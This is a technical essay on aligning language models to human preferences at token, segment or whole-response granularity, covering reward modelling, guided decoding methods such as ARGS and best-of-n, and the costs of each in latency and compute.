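# Aligning Language Models with Preferences by Token, by Segment or by Whole Response: Effects on Quality and Speed

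## The units in which a response is scored, selected and written

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it only to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, and at that stage it is often a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with text about a gambling act, a plant-breeding treaty and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training on what people want from an answer, replied in two sentences.

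Preference alignment shifts a model's output towards answers that people like better. Some methods train the model, while others leave it unchanged and intervene as it generates. In both cases, the evidence about what people want usually consists of judgements on complete answers, but the model produces its answer in small pieces. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this a "granularity mismatch" in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*. Granularity is the length of text that a method handles as one unit, and it affects both the quality of the answers and how long users wait for them.

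### Tokens, prefixes and responses

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, that token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This process, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the model emits a special end token. The finished answer is the response. A prefix is everything up to some token in the middle of the response, and a segment (also called a chunk or block) is a run of several tokens that a method treats as one unit.

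Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the response and *y*<sub>t</sub> for its token at position *t*. The probability that a model π gives to the whole response is the product of the probabilities it gave to each token along the way:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The probabilities of a response's tokens multiply, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give a response with probability 0.36. Ordinary generation never revises a token, so an unlucky early choice stays in the response and every later token has to continue from it.

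In an example adapted from Xiao and Zhu (2025), *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a customer writes: "My parcel was due on Monday and has not come. Where is it?" One response is courteous: "I am sorry about the delay. The parcel left our depot this morning. It should reach you by Thursday." Another is curt: "Late parcels are normal. Check again next week." If each word and each full stop counts as one token, the courteous response has 22 tokens in three grammatical sentences.

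### From comparisons to a score

Most people would pick the courteous response. A preference pair records that choice along with the prompt and both responses. Annotators could instead give each response a mark out of ten, but Xiao and Zhu point out that different annotators mark similar texts inconsistently, and that a model fitted to such absolute marks can perform worse as a result.

To turn comparisons into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring response *y*<sub>w</sub> to response *y*<sub>l</sub> depends only on the gap between their scores:

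$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the courteous response scores 2 and the curt one 0, the formula predicts that 88% of judgements will favour the courteous one. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 100 also give 88%, so the comparisons determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Two responses to different prompts can therefore have the same score without being equally good.

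A reward model is a neural network that learns to compute *r*. It is usually a language model with an added linear layer. The language model processes the prompt followed by the complete response, and the linear layer converts the internal representation at the last position into a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)) over the preference pairs. This loss is about 0.13 for a pair ranked correctly by a gap of 2 and about 2.13 for a pair ranked incorrectly by the same gap. After training, developers use the network to score one response at a time. The network can also score a prefix, but this training doesn't determine what that score should be.

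### The target that alignment methods aim at

It might seem that the next step is simply to find the response with the highest score. The trouble is that a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and pushing hard against it turns up text that scores well and reads badly. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away from the base model, the language model whose output is being aligned:

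$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the responses that the aligned model π produces. The right-hand term is the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the base model π<sub>ref</sub>. It is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over responses drawn from π. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

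This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy, π\*, multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities sum to one. Xiao and Zhu give the full derivation. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns the task into minimising the average of log π − log π<sub>ref</sub> − *r*/β. The last two terms together equal −log π\* − log *Z*, so the average is the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log *Z*, which does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are the same, so the best π is π\*.

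Suppose the base model is four times as likely to give the curt response as the courteous one, and their scores are 0 and 2, as before. At β = 1, the odds of the courteous response over the curt one are multiplied by e², about 7.4, which makes it nearly twice as likely. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 55, and the courteous response becomes almost fourteen times as likely. At β = 10, the reward hardly matters, and the curt response remains more likely. If the base model gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward.

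The sum *Z* has too many terms to compute exactly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>110</sup> different strings of 22 tokens, and the sum includes all of them and the strings of every other length. Practical methods therefore have to approximate π\* or use something similar.

Best-of-n is the simplest of these methods. The base model generates *n* complete responses independently, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *DIFFPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a baseline with *n* = 4. If a base model gives a good answer one time in five, four tries contain at least one good answer 59% of the time, but the user receives a good answer only if the reward model scores it highest. Best-of-n shifts the output toward higher-reward responses, as π\* does, though it does not reproduce π\* exactly, and *n* rather than β controls the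 size of the shift.

### One action or many

The discussion so far has treated the response as a single object. Researchers call this setup a contextual bandit, after the slot machine. The prompt is the context, each possible response is an arm, and pulling an arm is a single step that yields one reward.

The alternative is to treat generation as a Markov decision process, the standard framework for sequential choices. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets this out for language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and an action is the next token. Each chosen token is added to the state, and the process stops at the end token. A reward function can then score every token in its context, and the Bradley-Terry formula still applies once the sum of a response's token rewards replaces *r*(*x*, *y*).

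Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known training method, combines the two pictures. Its reward model comes from the bandit picture and scores whole responses, while its usual optimiser, proximal policy optimization (PPO), works token by token. To join them, practitioners place the entire reward on the last token, and each earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues call this an interesting contradiction.

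*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects that the bandit picture gives no feedback on individual tokens, and Yang and colleagues expect a reward that arrives only at the end to make training noisier and require more samples. Xiao and Zhu reply, in effect, that the final reward does reach every token, because the update at each position uses all the reward that accumulates from there to the end. Both points hold. In the courteous response, "sorry" and "depot" each get a signal, but it is the same signal unless another model estimates how promising each prefix was.

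A reward for each token can be learned from the same preference pairs, but the pairs constrain only the sum of those rewards. A total of 2 could be assigned entirely to the final full stop, or split into 1 for "sorry" and 1 for "Thursday", and both versions would predict the same human choices. Any method that produces token scores from judgements of whole responses therefore relies on an assumption about how to divide the credit, and its results depend partly on how good that assumption is.

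The two pictures do agree on the target. When the only reward is the score of the complete response, the ideal distribution π\* breaks down into token choices without any loss:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\;\Big|\;x,\,y_{\le t}\Big]$$

The second factor is an average over all the ways the base model might finish the response after choosing that token. If a method that picks single tokens could compute this average exactly, it would generate exactly the same mix of responses as one that reweights whole texts. The average is hard to compute because a reward model scores finished responses, and these responses have not been written yet. Many methods use a simpler quantity, the value of a prefix, which is the plain average reward of the base model's completions of that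 prefix.

### Four choices under one word

Much of the literature treats granularity as one setting, running from fine to coarse. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, for instance, sort reward models into general and fine-grained ones. That is reasonable for reward models, but an alignment method has four units to choose, and they can all differ:

- the unit scored, meaning the text to which a reward model or similar judge attaches a number;
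- the unit selected, meaning the text that the method keeps or discards in one decision;
- the unit generated in one pass, meaning how many token positions a single run of the model fills;
- the unit credited in training, meaning the piece of text to which the training signal applies.

Best-of-n generates text token by token but scores and selects whole responses. MARA, described in *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), instead uses a small network to accept or reject each token, though the network's training reward comes from a score for the whole response. DiffPO (Chen and colleagues) rewrites a complete draft by parallel decoding, in which the model predicts many tokens in one pass and revises them in later passes.

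| Method | Unit scored | Unit selected | Unit generated in one pass | Unit credited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Response | Response | Token | None: the base model stays fixed |
| RLHF with PPO | Response | None: the model samples as usual | Token | Token, from a reward placed on the last one |
| MARA | Response, during training | Token | Token | Each accept-or-reject decision |
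| DiffPO | Response, when building training data | None: the user gets the rewritten draft | Block of up to 256 tokens | Each token position, against the best-scoring response |

Treating these choices as one leads to weak arguments, because a method can satisfy preferences about whole answers without generating each answer in one pass. Best-of-n does this, and in tests by Chen and colleagues it raised one 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 22% to 35% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended questions. Yet the same paper gives as a reason for aligning whole texts at once that preferences concern the style and format of complete answers, while models generate by token. Parallel decoding may well be worth having for its speed, but the case for it depends on timing measurements rather than on the unit in which people state their preferences.

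### Two meanings of "sentence-level"

The term "sentence level" is confusing because papers use it in two senses. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), Qiu and colleagues mean grammatical sentences. A segmentation program finds the boundaries, and the reward model scores each sentence. Chen and colleagues use the term for the complete output, and Zhang and colleagues use it for preferences between whole responses. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses it for a reward on the entire response, and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) applies "sentence-wise" to the bandit formulation, where the whole response is one action.

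The wider use of "sentence" to mean a whole response may come from machine translation, where the text to be scored was often a single sentence. It is misleading when applied to chat assistants. The courteous reply about the parcel is three units if "sentence" means a grammatical sentence, but one if it means the whole response, and a long answer might be forty units or one. A result showing that "sentence-level" scoring beats token-level scoring is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which unit the experimenters used. "Grammatical sentence" and "whole response" are safer terms.

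### The loop of guided generation

Most methods that intervene during generation share one loop, whatever their unit:

1. Propose: starting from the current prefix, the base model generates several candidate continuations of a set length.
2. Score: a reward model, a value estimate or some other judge gives each candidate a number.
3. Keep one: the method takes the highest-scoring candidate, or draws one at random with better odds for higher scores.
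4. Continue: the kept candidate joins the prefix, and the loop starts again unless the response has ended.

This loop is token-level guidance when each candidate is one token long, and best-of-n when candidates run to the end token, because it then runs only once. Segments are between these two lengths, and their boundaries can be set by a fixed token count, by punctuation and grammar, or by changes in the score. MARA is a variant that checks candidate tokens in order of probability and keeps the first one its network accepts. DiffPO does not use the loop, because it starts from a finished draft.

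A token-level method makes 22 decisions to write the courteous reply about the late parcel. After "I am", for example, it might choose among "sorry", "afraid" and "unable". A method that works by grammatical sentence makes three decisions. After keeping "I am sorry about the delay.", it might compare "The parcel left our depot this morning." with "Could you send me the order number?" If the model has no access to the shipping records, the question is the better continuation, even though the statement looks more helpful at that point. The judge has to rank the question higher before the rest of the reply exists. Best-of-n makes one decision, among complete replies.

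## What guided generation costs at each granularity

Guided generation runs a base model and a reward model, and the length of each candidate determines how the work is split between them. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted the passes for responses of up to 128 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-20 took 2,560 base-model passes and 20 reward-model calls. Token-level guidance with 40 candidates at each step took 128 base-model passes and 5,120 reward-model calls. Their segment method, CARDS, averaged 833 base-model passes and 39 reward-model calls. These counts don't show which method is fastest, because some passes take longer than others and some can run at the same time.

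### Counting the work

Suppose a response has *L* tokens and a method builds it from segments of *m* tokens, with *k* candidates for each segment. If the candidates run side by side, the base model takes *L* steps in sequence. It generates *kL* tokens, and the method throws away (*k* − 1)*L* of them. The reward model makes *kL*/*m* evaluations. If it rereads the whole prefix with every candidate, the number of tokens it reads is

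$$k\,(m+2m+\cdots+L)=\frac{kL(L+m)}{2m}$$

Best-of-n is the case *m* = *L*. Token-level guidance (*m* = 1) differs from the formula in one way, because a single base-model pass scores every token in the vocabulary. Proposing ten candidates therefore takes no more base-model compute than proposing one, and none of the base model's generation is wasted.

For a response of 256 tokens, leaving out the prompt, the counts are:

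| Method | Base-model steps in sequence | Tokens generated | Tokens thrown away | Reward evaluations | Tokens the reward model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level, 10 candidates | 256 | 256 | 0 | 2,560 | 328,960 |
| Segments of 32 tokens, 4 candidates | 256 | 1,024 | 768 | 32 | 4,608 |
| Best-of-4 | 256 | 1,024 | 768 | 4 | 1,024 |

Leaving out the prompt understates the computation that token-level guidance needs. A reward model that doesn't reuse earlier computation must process the prompt again at every evaluation. A 1,000-token prompt therefore adds 2.56 million tokens to process with token-level guidance, 32,000 with segment-level guidance and 4,000 with best-of-4.

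### Why a model reads faster than it writes

To process a token, a chip must move the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic units, which use each weight in one multiplication and one addition. At two bytes per weight, the chip performs one operation per byte moved. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a usual range of one to two operations per byte for generating a single token.

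The Google TPU v4 chips used in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) can perform 275 trillion operations a second but read only 1.2 trillion bytes from memory in that time, or about 229 operations for each byte. On one such chip, an 8-billion-parameter model (16 GB of weights) would need about 13 milliseconds to load its weights and 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so the arithmetic units would be idle for almost the whole step.

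Reading known text avoids most of this waste because all the tokens are available at the start, so the chip can load each weight once and apply it to all of them. Generation can't do this within one response, because each token depends on the one before. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes reading as often limited by computation and generation as limited by memory.

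Pope and colleagues ran the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on 64 chips. It read 2,048 tokens in 0.29 seconds but took 1.82 seconds to generate 64 tokens per response, so generating each token of a response took about 200 times longer than reading one. Because the chips generated 64 responses at once, generation used only about three times as much chip time per token as reading.

In tests on a layer of GPT-3, *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) found that more computing power barely sped up generation, while memory bandwidth mattered much more for generation than for reading the prompt. Memory bandwidth has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson report that it rose only 17-fold on NVIDIA's chips from 2012 to 2022, while 64-bit arithmetic speed rose 80-fold.

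In guided generation, a reward model can score a 32-token segment in roughly the time it takes to score one token, while the base model takes 32 steps to write that segment. Longer segments therefore reduce waiting time mainly because generation stops less often for a score.

### What the key-value cache saves

For each token, a language model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. *EL-Attention* (2021) describes the standard shortcut of storing them for reuse. Without this key-value cache, generating 256 tokens would mean reprocessing the prefix at every step, about 33,000 tokens in all. With the cache, the model processes only one new token per step. Each step still takes longer as the text grows, because the model has to use the keys and values of every earlier token. *SweetSpot* (2026) describes the computation per generated token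 as linear in sequence length.

A reward model can also keep a cache, so that it processes only the new tokens of each candidate, *kL* in total, whatever the segment length. In the 256-token example, this cuts the tokens processed from 328,960 to 2,560 for token-level guidance and from 4,608 to 1,024 for the segment method. Best-of-4 stays at 1,024 because it already processes each token only once. The cache removes most of the extra processing that short segments cause, but it doesn't reduce the number of evaluations. It also works smoothly only if the language model and the reward model divide text into the same tokens. Otherwise they have to exchange plain text, and a new word piece can change how the reward model splits the end of the prefix, which invalidates the cached entries for that part.

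A reward model that scores every possible next token in one pass also cuts the work. In the example, it needs 256 passes instead of 2,560 evaluations, and with a cache it reads about 256 tokens. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.99 seconds per response with such a model on a summarisation dataset, compared with 19.4 seconds with ordinary token-level guidance.

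### When extra candidates add little delay

On an otherwise idle machine, generating four candidates should take about as long as generating one, because the chip can load each weight once and apply it to the latest token of all four. Going by the TPU v4 figures, about 229 tokens could share a load before the arithmetic took longer than the memory traffic. Real systems reach their limits sooner, but Pope and colleagues raised the batch to 64 sequences with "negligible latency impact", and they mention drawing several samples from one prompt as a way to fill the batch.

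The caches limit this. *Bifurcated Attention* (Athiwaratkun, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) splits the memory traffic of generation into loading the weights, which takes the same traffic for any number of candidates, and loading the caches, which takes more as candidates become more numerous or longer. Caches also take up memory. Pope and colleagues calculated that, for a version of PaLM with conventional multi-head attention, their 64 chips could hold 128 sequences of 1,320 tokens or 512 sequences of 330.

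Model designers can shrink the cache by using multi-query attention, which Shazeer (2019) proposed in *Fast Transformer Decoding*. In this design, all the attention heads of a layer share one set of keys and values. With multi-query attention and a better division of the cache among chips, the same hardware could hold 512 sequences of 10,700 tokens each.

The prompt's keys and values are identical for all of its candidates, but ordinary attention code loads a separate copy for each one. With a 2,000-token prompt and four candidates that have reached 256 tokens, it loads 4 × 2,256 = 9,024 token entries per step. Loading the shared part once reduces this to 2,000 + 4 × 256 = 3,024 without changing the output. In a segment search, the candidates also share the text already kept, so it too can be loaded once.

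Athiwaratkun and colleagues measured speedups of over 2.1 times for 16 samples and over 6.2 times for 32, on a 7-billion-parameter model with more than 8,000 tokens of context. With a 16-billion-parameter code model, they could generate 128 candidates instead of 5, which raised the chance that at least one was correct from 59.0% to 84.6%. When they kept only the three candidates with the highest average log-probability, the success rate rose less, from 55.2% to 58.1%.

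Irregular segment lengths and model architecture make batching less effective than these results suggest. CARDS ends a segment where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, so responses in a batch finish their segments at different times. Li and colleagues tried a common stopping point for the whole batch, based on average uncertainty. With four prompts at a time, the number of base-model calls rose from 568 to 927 and the average reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74. Architecture matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Different candidates may need different sub-networks, so a larger batch can require loading more weights.

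### Latency, throughput and total computation

Latency is how long one user waits. Throughput is how many tokens or responses the server delivers per second to everyone. Total computation is all the work that both models do, including work on text that nobody sees. Improving one can worsen another. When Pope and colleagues went from 64 sequences at a time to 512, the wait for 64 tokens rose from 1.82 to 6.0 seconds, while output rose from about 2,250 to 5,460 tokens a second. (The two setups also stored the weights in different number formats.)

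The next table applies the cost model to the 256-token response. It assumes that the base model and the reward model each have 8 billion parameters, a cache and a dedicated TPU v4 chip. The times are idealised because they include only weight loading and the main arithmetic. Total work is the number of tokens the two models process, relative to generation without guidance.

| Method | Wait for first visible text | Wait for full response | Total work |
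|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.01 s | 3.4 s | 1 |
| Token-level, 10 candidates | 0.03 s | 6.8 s | 11 |
| Token-level, whole vocabulary scored in one pass | 0.01–0.03 s | 3.4–6.8 s | 2 |
| Segments of 32 tokens, 4 candidates | 0.44 s | 3.5 s | 8 |
| Best-of-4 | 3.5 s | 3.5 s | 8 |

On an idle machine, segment-level guidance and best-of-4 are barely slower than unguided generation. Token-level guidance takes twice as long because the base model must wait for a reward-model pass after every token. The whole-vocabulary version can avoid this wait if the two models run simultaneously, since its reward model needs only the prefix, not the candidates. Without a cache, ordinary token-level guidance would take about 23 seconds, because its later scoring passes would each process more than 2,000 tokens.

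Ma and Patterson distinguish two kinds of latency, time to first token and time to completion, and the difference matters for a chat assistant. The segment method can show its first 32 tokens in less than half a second, while best-of-4 can't show anything until every candidate is finished and scored.

A busy server has little idle compute for extra candidates, because operators who want high throughput already fill the batch with requests from different users. A server with room for 128 sequences can handle 128 users without guidance but only 32 with four candidates each, and the reward model also needs resources. The last column of the table is the better guide in this case. Whole-vocabulary scoring takes about twice as much compute as no guidance, and the two methods that seemed to add almost no overhead take eight times as much.

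These ratios depend heavily on the size of the reward model. In some experiments, *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) guides a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. With models of these sizes, the total work of ordinary token-level guidance with a cache falls from 11 to about 2, because nearly all its extra work is in the small model. Segment-level guidance and best-of-4 fall only to 4.4, because the large model generates the tokens they discard.

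Papers that report only computation or only waiting time can rank the same methods differently. Xu and colleagues write that best-of-16 needs 16 times more inference time on the base model. That is correct for total computation, but if the 16 candidates run in parallel, a user might wait little longer than for one.

The counts from Li and colleagues can also make CARDS look faster than it is. CARDS generates about a third as many tokens as best-of-20, but it generates candidate segments one at a time until one is accepted, so its 833 steps run in sequence. Best-of-20 takes only 128 sequential steps when run as a single batch. CARDS would be much better on a crowded server, but a lone user on an idle one could wait about six times longer for it. The number of candidates also matters. Li and colleagues found CARDS faster than token-level guidance with 40 candidates per step, while Xu and colleagues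 found it slower than token-level guidance with 10.

### The comparison with training

A model aligned by training writes its 256 tokens in 256 steps, with no reward model and no discarded candidates. The extra computation happens beforehand, during training. Rashid and colleagues point out that PPO has to run two additional models alongside the one it trains, and that direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, has to run one. Developers also have to repeat the training when the preference data changes.

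Guided generation usually needs a trained reward model too, but training one takes less compute than aligning the base model, and a small reward model can guide a large base model. If aligning the base model takes *C* more compute than training the reward model, and guidance adds *c* to each response, aligning the base model uses less compute overall after *C*/*c* responses. A popular assistant with stable preferences will pass that point quickly, but a model that serves few requests, or whose preferences differ between users, may never reach it.

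## Why a reward model for whole responses can misjudge unfinished ones

Token-level guidance needs a score for text that breaks off mid-sentence. An ordinary reward model will produce one, although it was trained only on complete responses. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) proposed using these scores to choose every token of a response. Later work disputes how well the scores judge unfinished text.

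### How ARGS chooses a token

ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) leaves both models unchanged and repeats four steps for each token:

1. The base model computes the probability of every possible next token, and ARGS keeps the *k* most likely.
2. ARGS appends each of these candidates to the prefix, and the reward model scores each extended prefix.
3. ARGS multiplies the reward by a weight *w* and adds it to the candidate's log-probability.
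4. The greedy version takes the candidate with the highest total. The sampling version draws one at random, with probability proportional to exp(*s*/τ), where τ is a temperature.

The total for a candidate token *v* is

$$s(v)=\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})+w\cdot r\big(x,[y_{<t},v]\big)$$

Suppose the reply about the late parcel has reached "I am", with *k* = 3 and *w* = 1.5. The numbers are invented:

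| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | Reward of the extended prefix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| afraid | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| unable | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.5 | −3.05 |

Unguided greedy decoding would pick "sorry", but greedy ARGS picks "afraid". The sampling version at τ = 0.7 picks "afraid" 63% of the time and "sorry" 36%. Some papers, such as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), describe ARGS as adding the reward to the logits, the model's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. This gives the same choice because logits and log-probabilities differ by a constant that all candidates share.

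At τ = 1, ARGS has the same form as the exact rule for choosing tokens under π\*, except that the exact rule averages exp(*r*/β) over all the ways the base model might finish the response, while ARGS uses exp(*w*·*r*) for the unfinished text. ARGS therefore works only as well as exp(*w*·*r*) approximates that average.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between assistant responses. Their reward model picked the preferred response in 74.58% of held-out pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, as measured by the same reward model that guided it. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as better than or equal to the greedy one on 64.33% of 300 prompts.

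Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, though. In one published example, its output contains the same question three times, about how many strings of lights the user wants to connect. Against ordinary top-*k* sampling, ARGS won or tied only 54.33% of the time, so if more than about 9% of the comparisons were ties, it lost more often than it won.

As the weight *w* on the reward model's scores for prefixes increased, the same model's average score for finished responses rose and then fell. This may be another sign of a problem with scoring prefixes. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward.

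### What training on complete responses leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, argue that the problem comes from the training loss. If a response's score is the sum of its token rewards, a prefix's score is the sum up to that point, but preference pairs constrain only the full sum. They conclude that a reward model can fit the data perfectly and still give a prefix any score.

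A small example shows the damage this could do. A customer asks when a parcel will arrive, every response is two tokens long, and the reward model has learned these scores:

| Complete response | Score |
|---|---|
| Thursday morning | 3 |
| Thursday probably | 2 |
| Soon hopefully | 1 |
| Soon enough | 0 |

Suppose the same reward model scores the prefix "Thursday" at −1 and the prefix "Soon" at 2. If the base model assigns equal probability to the two first tokens, ARGS picks "Soon", and the response can then score at most 1, less than either response beginning with "Thursday". More comparisons between complete responses wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the training loss doesn't depend on the two prefix scores.

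Rashid and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which every prefix scores zero and the whole reward appears at the last token. The base model then chooses every token before the last without guidance.

The argument shows what the loss permits, but a trained network may behave quite differently. A reward model uses the same weights for prefixes and complete responses, so some of what it has learned should carry over. Experiments by Rashid and colleagues suggest that it does, to a degree that varies by task. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward was −0.11 with ordinary sampling, 1.57 with ARGS and 2.2 with best-of-10. ARGS would be unlikely to achieve most of best-of-10's gain if the prefix scores it uses were arbitrary. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, the averages were −0.18, 0.01 and 1.15, and the gain from ARGS was close to the margin of error.

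They also compared prefix scores directly with human judgement. Two people chose the more promising summary in each of 40 pairs, some of them cut short. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50% of those cut to a quarter of their length, 43% of those cut to a half and 50% of those cut to three quarters. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten pairs at each length, and fewer once ties were removed.

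### Three things a prefix score could mean

Even a well-behaved prefix score could measure different things:

- the quality of the text so far, as a reader would judge it;
- the expected reward of the base model's completions, which is the value of the prefix;
- the reward of the best completion.

These can point to different choices. Suppose the parcel reply has reached "I am sorry about the delay." and there are three candidates for the next sentence. The scores and probabilities are again invented:

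| Next sentence | Quality so far | Possible final rewards | Expected reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel left our depot this morning. | 2.0 | 0 (90%) or 2 (10%) | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Could you send me the order number? | 1.0 | 2 (90%) or 1 (10%) | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| There are three possible reasons. | 0.5 | 3 (20%) or 0.5 (80%) | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The statement about the depot reads best, but it is a guess and usually turns out wrong. Asking for the order number nearly always leads to a decent reply. The list of reasons is usually padding but occasionally excellent.

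Quality so far has no place in the alignment objective, because it rewards only complete responses. Expected reward is the right measure if the base model will write the rest without guidance. Best reward matters if the later steps search well enough to find that completion. The exact target π\* ranks prefixes by a quantity between expected and best reward:

$$\beta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\;\Big|\;x,\,y_{\le t}\Big]$$

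For large β this is close to the expected reward, and as β shrinks it approaches the best reward. At β = 1, the question scores higher than the list of reasons, 1.93 to 1.67. At β = 0.5, the list scores higher, 2.21 to 1.95. So the right ranking of two prefixes can depend on how strongly the method optimizes for reward, and a single fixed score for each prefix can't be right for every β.

### How well prefix scores predict the outcome

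In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary reward models on pairs of HH-RLHF responses cut to the same number of tokens. The models gave the higher score to the prefix of the response that people had preferred in full for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%.

Their ideal is a reward model with "score consistency", meaning that if one response scores at least as high as another, each prefix of the first also scores at least as high as the second's prefix of the same length. They prove that guiding generation with such a model finds the highest-scoring response at any granularity.

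However, the condition is too strict to be useful when applied to every possible response. In the example above, the list of reasons can lead to a better or a worse reply than the question does. The condition requires the list's prefix to score at least as high as the question's in the first case and no higher in the second, so the two prefixes must tie. Guidance then has no basis for choosing between them.

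The measured rates should therefore not be judged against 100%. Even with complete responses, the reward model of Khanov and colleagues agreed with the human choice in only about 75% of HH-RLHF pairs. It is also hard to predict from five tokens how a response will turn out. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human readers, and these models picked the prefix of the eventually preferred response less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. The rate can fall below 50% because ties count as failures. The reward models agreed with these AI judges on more than 65% of prefix pairs at every length, which suggests that their prefix scores track the quality of the text already written more closely than the eventual outcome.

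As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose SP-PRM, which trains the reward model further on pairs of truncated responses. Each truncated pair keeps the label of the complete pair it came from. The method drops any pair in which a second reward model scores the prefix of the rejected response higher, and it gives more weight to pairs that the second model separates clearly. After this training, agreement with the final choice reached about 65% at 50 tokens but was still only a little above 55% at 5 tokens.

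The effect on responses was clearest in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 1-billion-parameter model solved 54.0% of them without guidance, 45.5% with ARGS and the original reward model, and 52.5% with ARGS and SP-PRM. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 61.5%, 55.0% and 61.0%. SP-PRM recovered most of the accuracy lost with ARGS but didn't make ARGS better than no guidance. Token-level beam search, which keeps several prefixes at each step instead of one, beat no guidance with either reward model. With the original reward model, it solved 54.5% of the problems for the smaller model and 63.5% for the larger. With SP-PRM, it solved 57.0% and 66.0%.

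Gains elsewhere are harder to attribute to better prefix scores. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 compared a 3-billion-parameter model's guided responses with its unguided ones. SP-PRM raised the win-or-tie rate of a search over 30-token segments from 68.0% to 74.3%. It lowered the rate for best-of-16 from 69% to 67% but raised the rate for best-of-64 from 71.7% to 77.7%, even though best-of-64 never scores an unfinished response. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra training or the second reward model, and would appear with any unit of selection.

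The filter seems essential in this setup. When Xie and colleagues trained on truncated pairs without it, the win-or-tie rate of ARGS fell from 56.3% to 46.0%, and the model produced repetitive text. Yet Rashid and colleagues recommend training on unfiltered truncated pairs, and report higher rewards than with ARGS on Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback.

### Scores at the ends of segments

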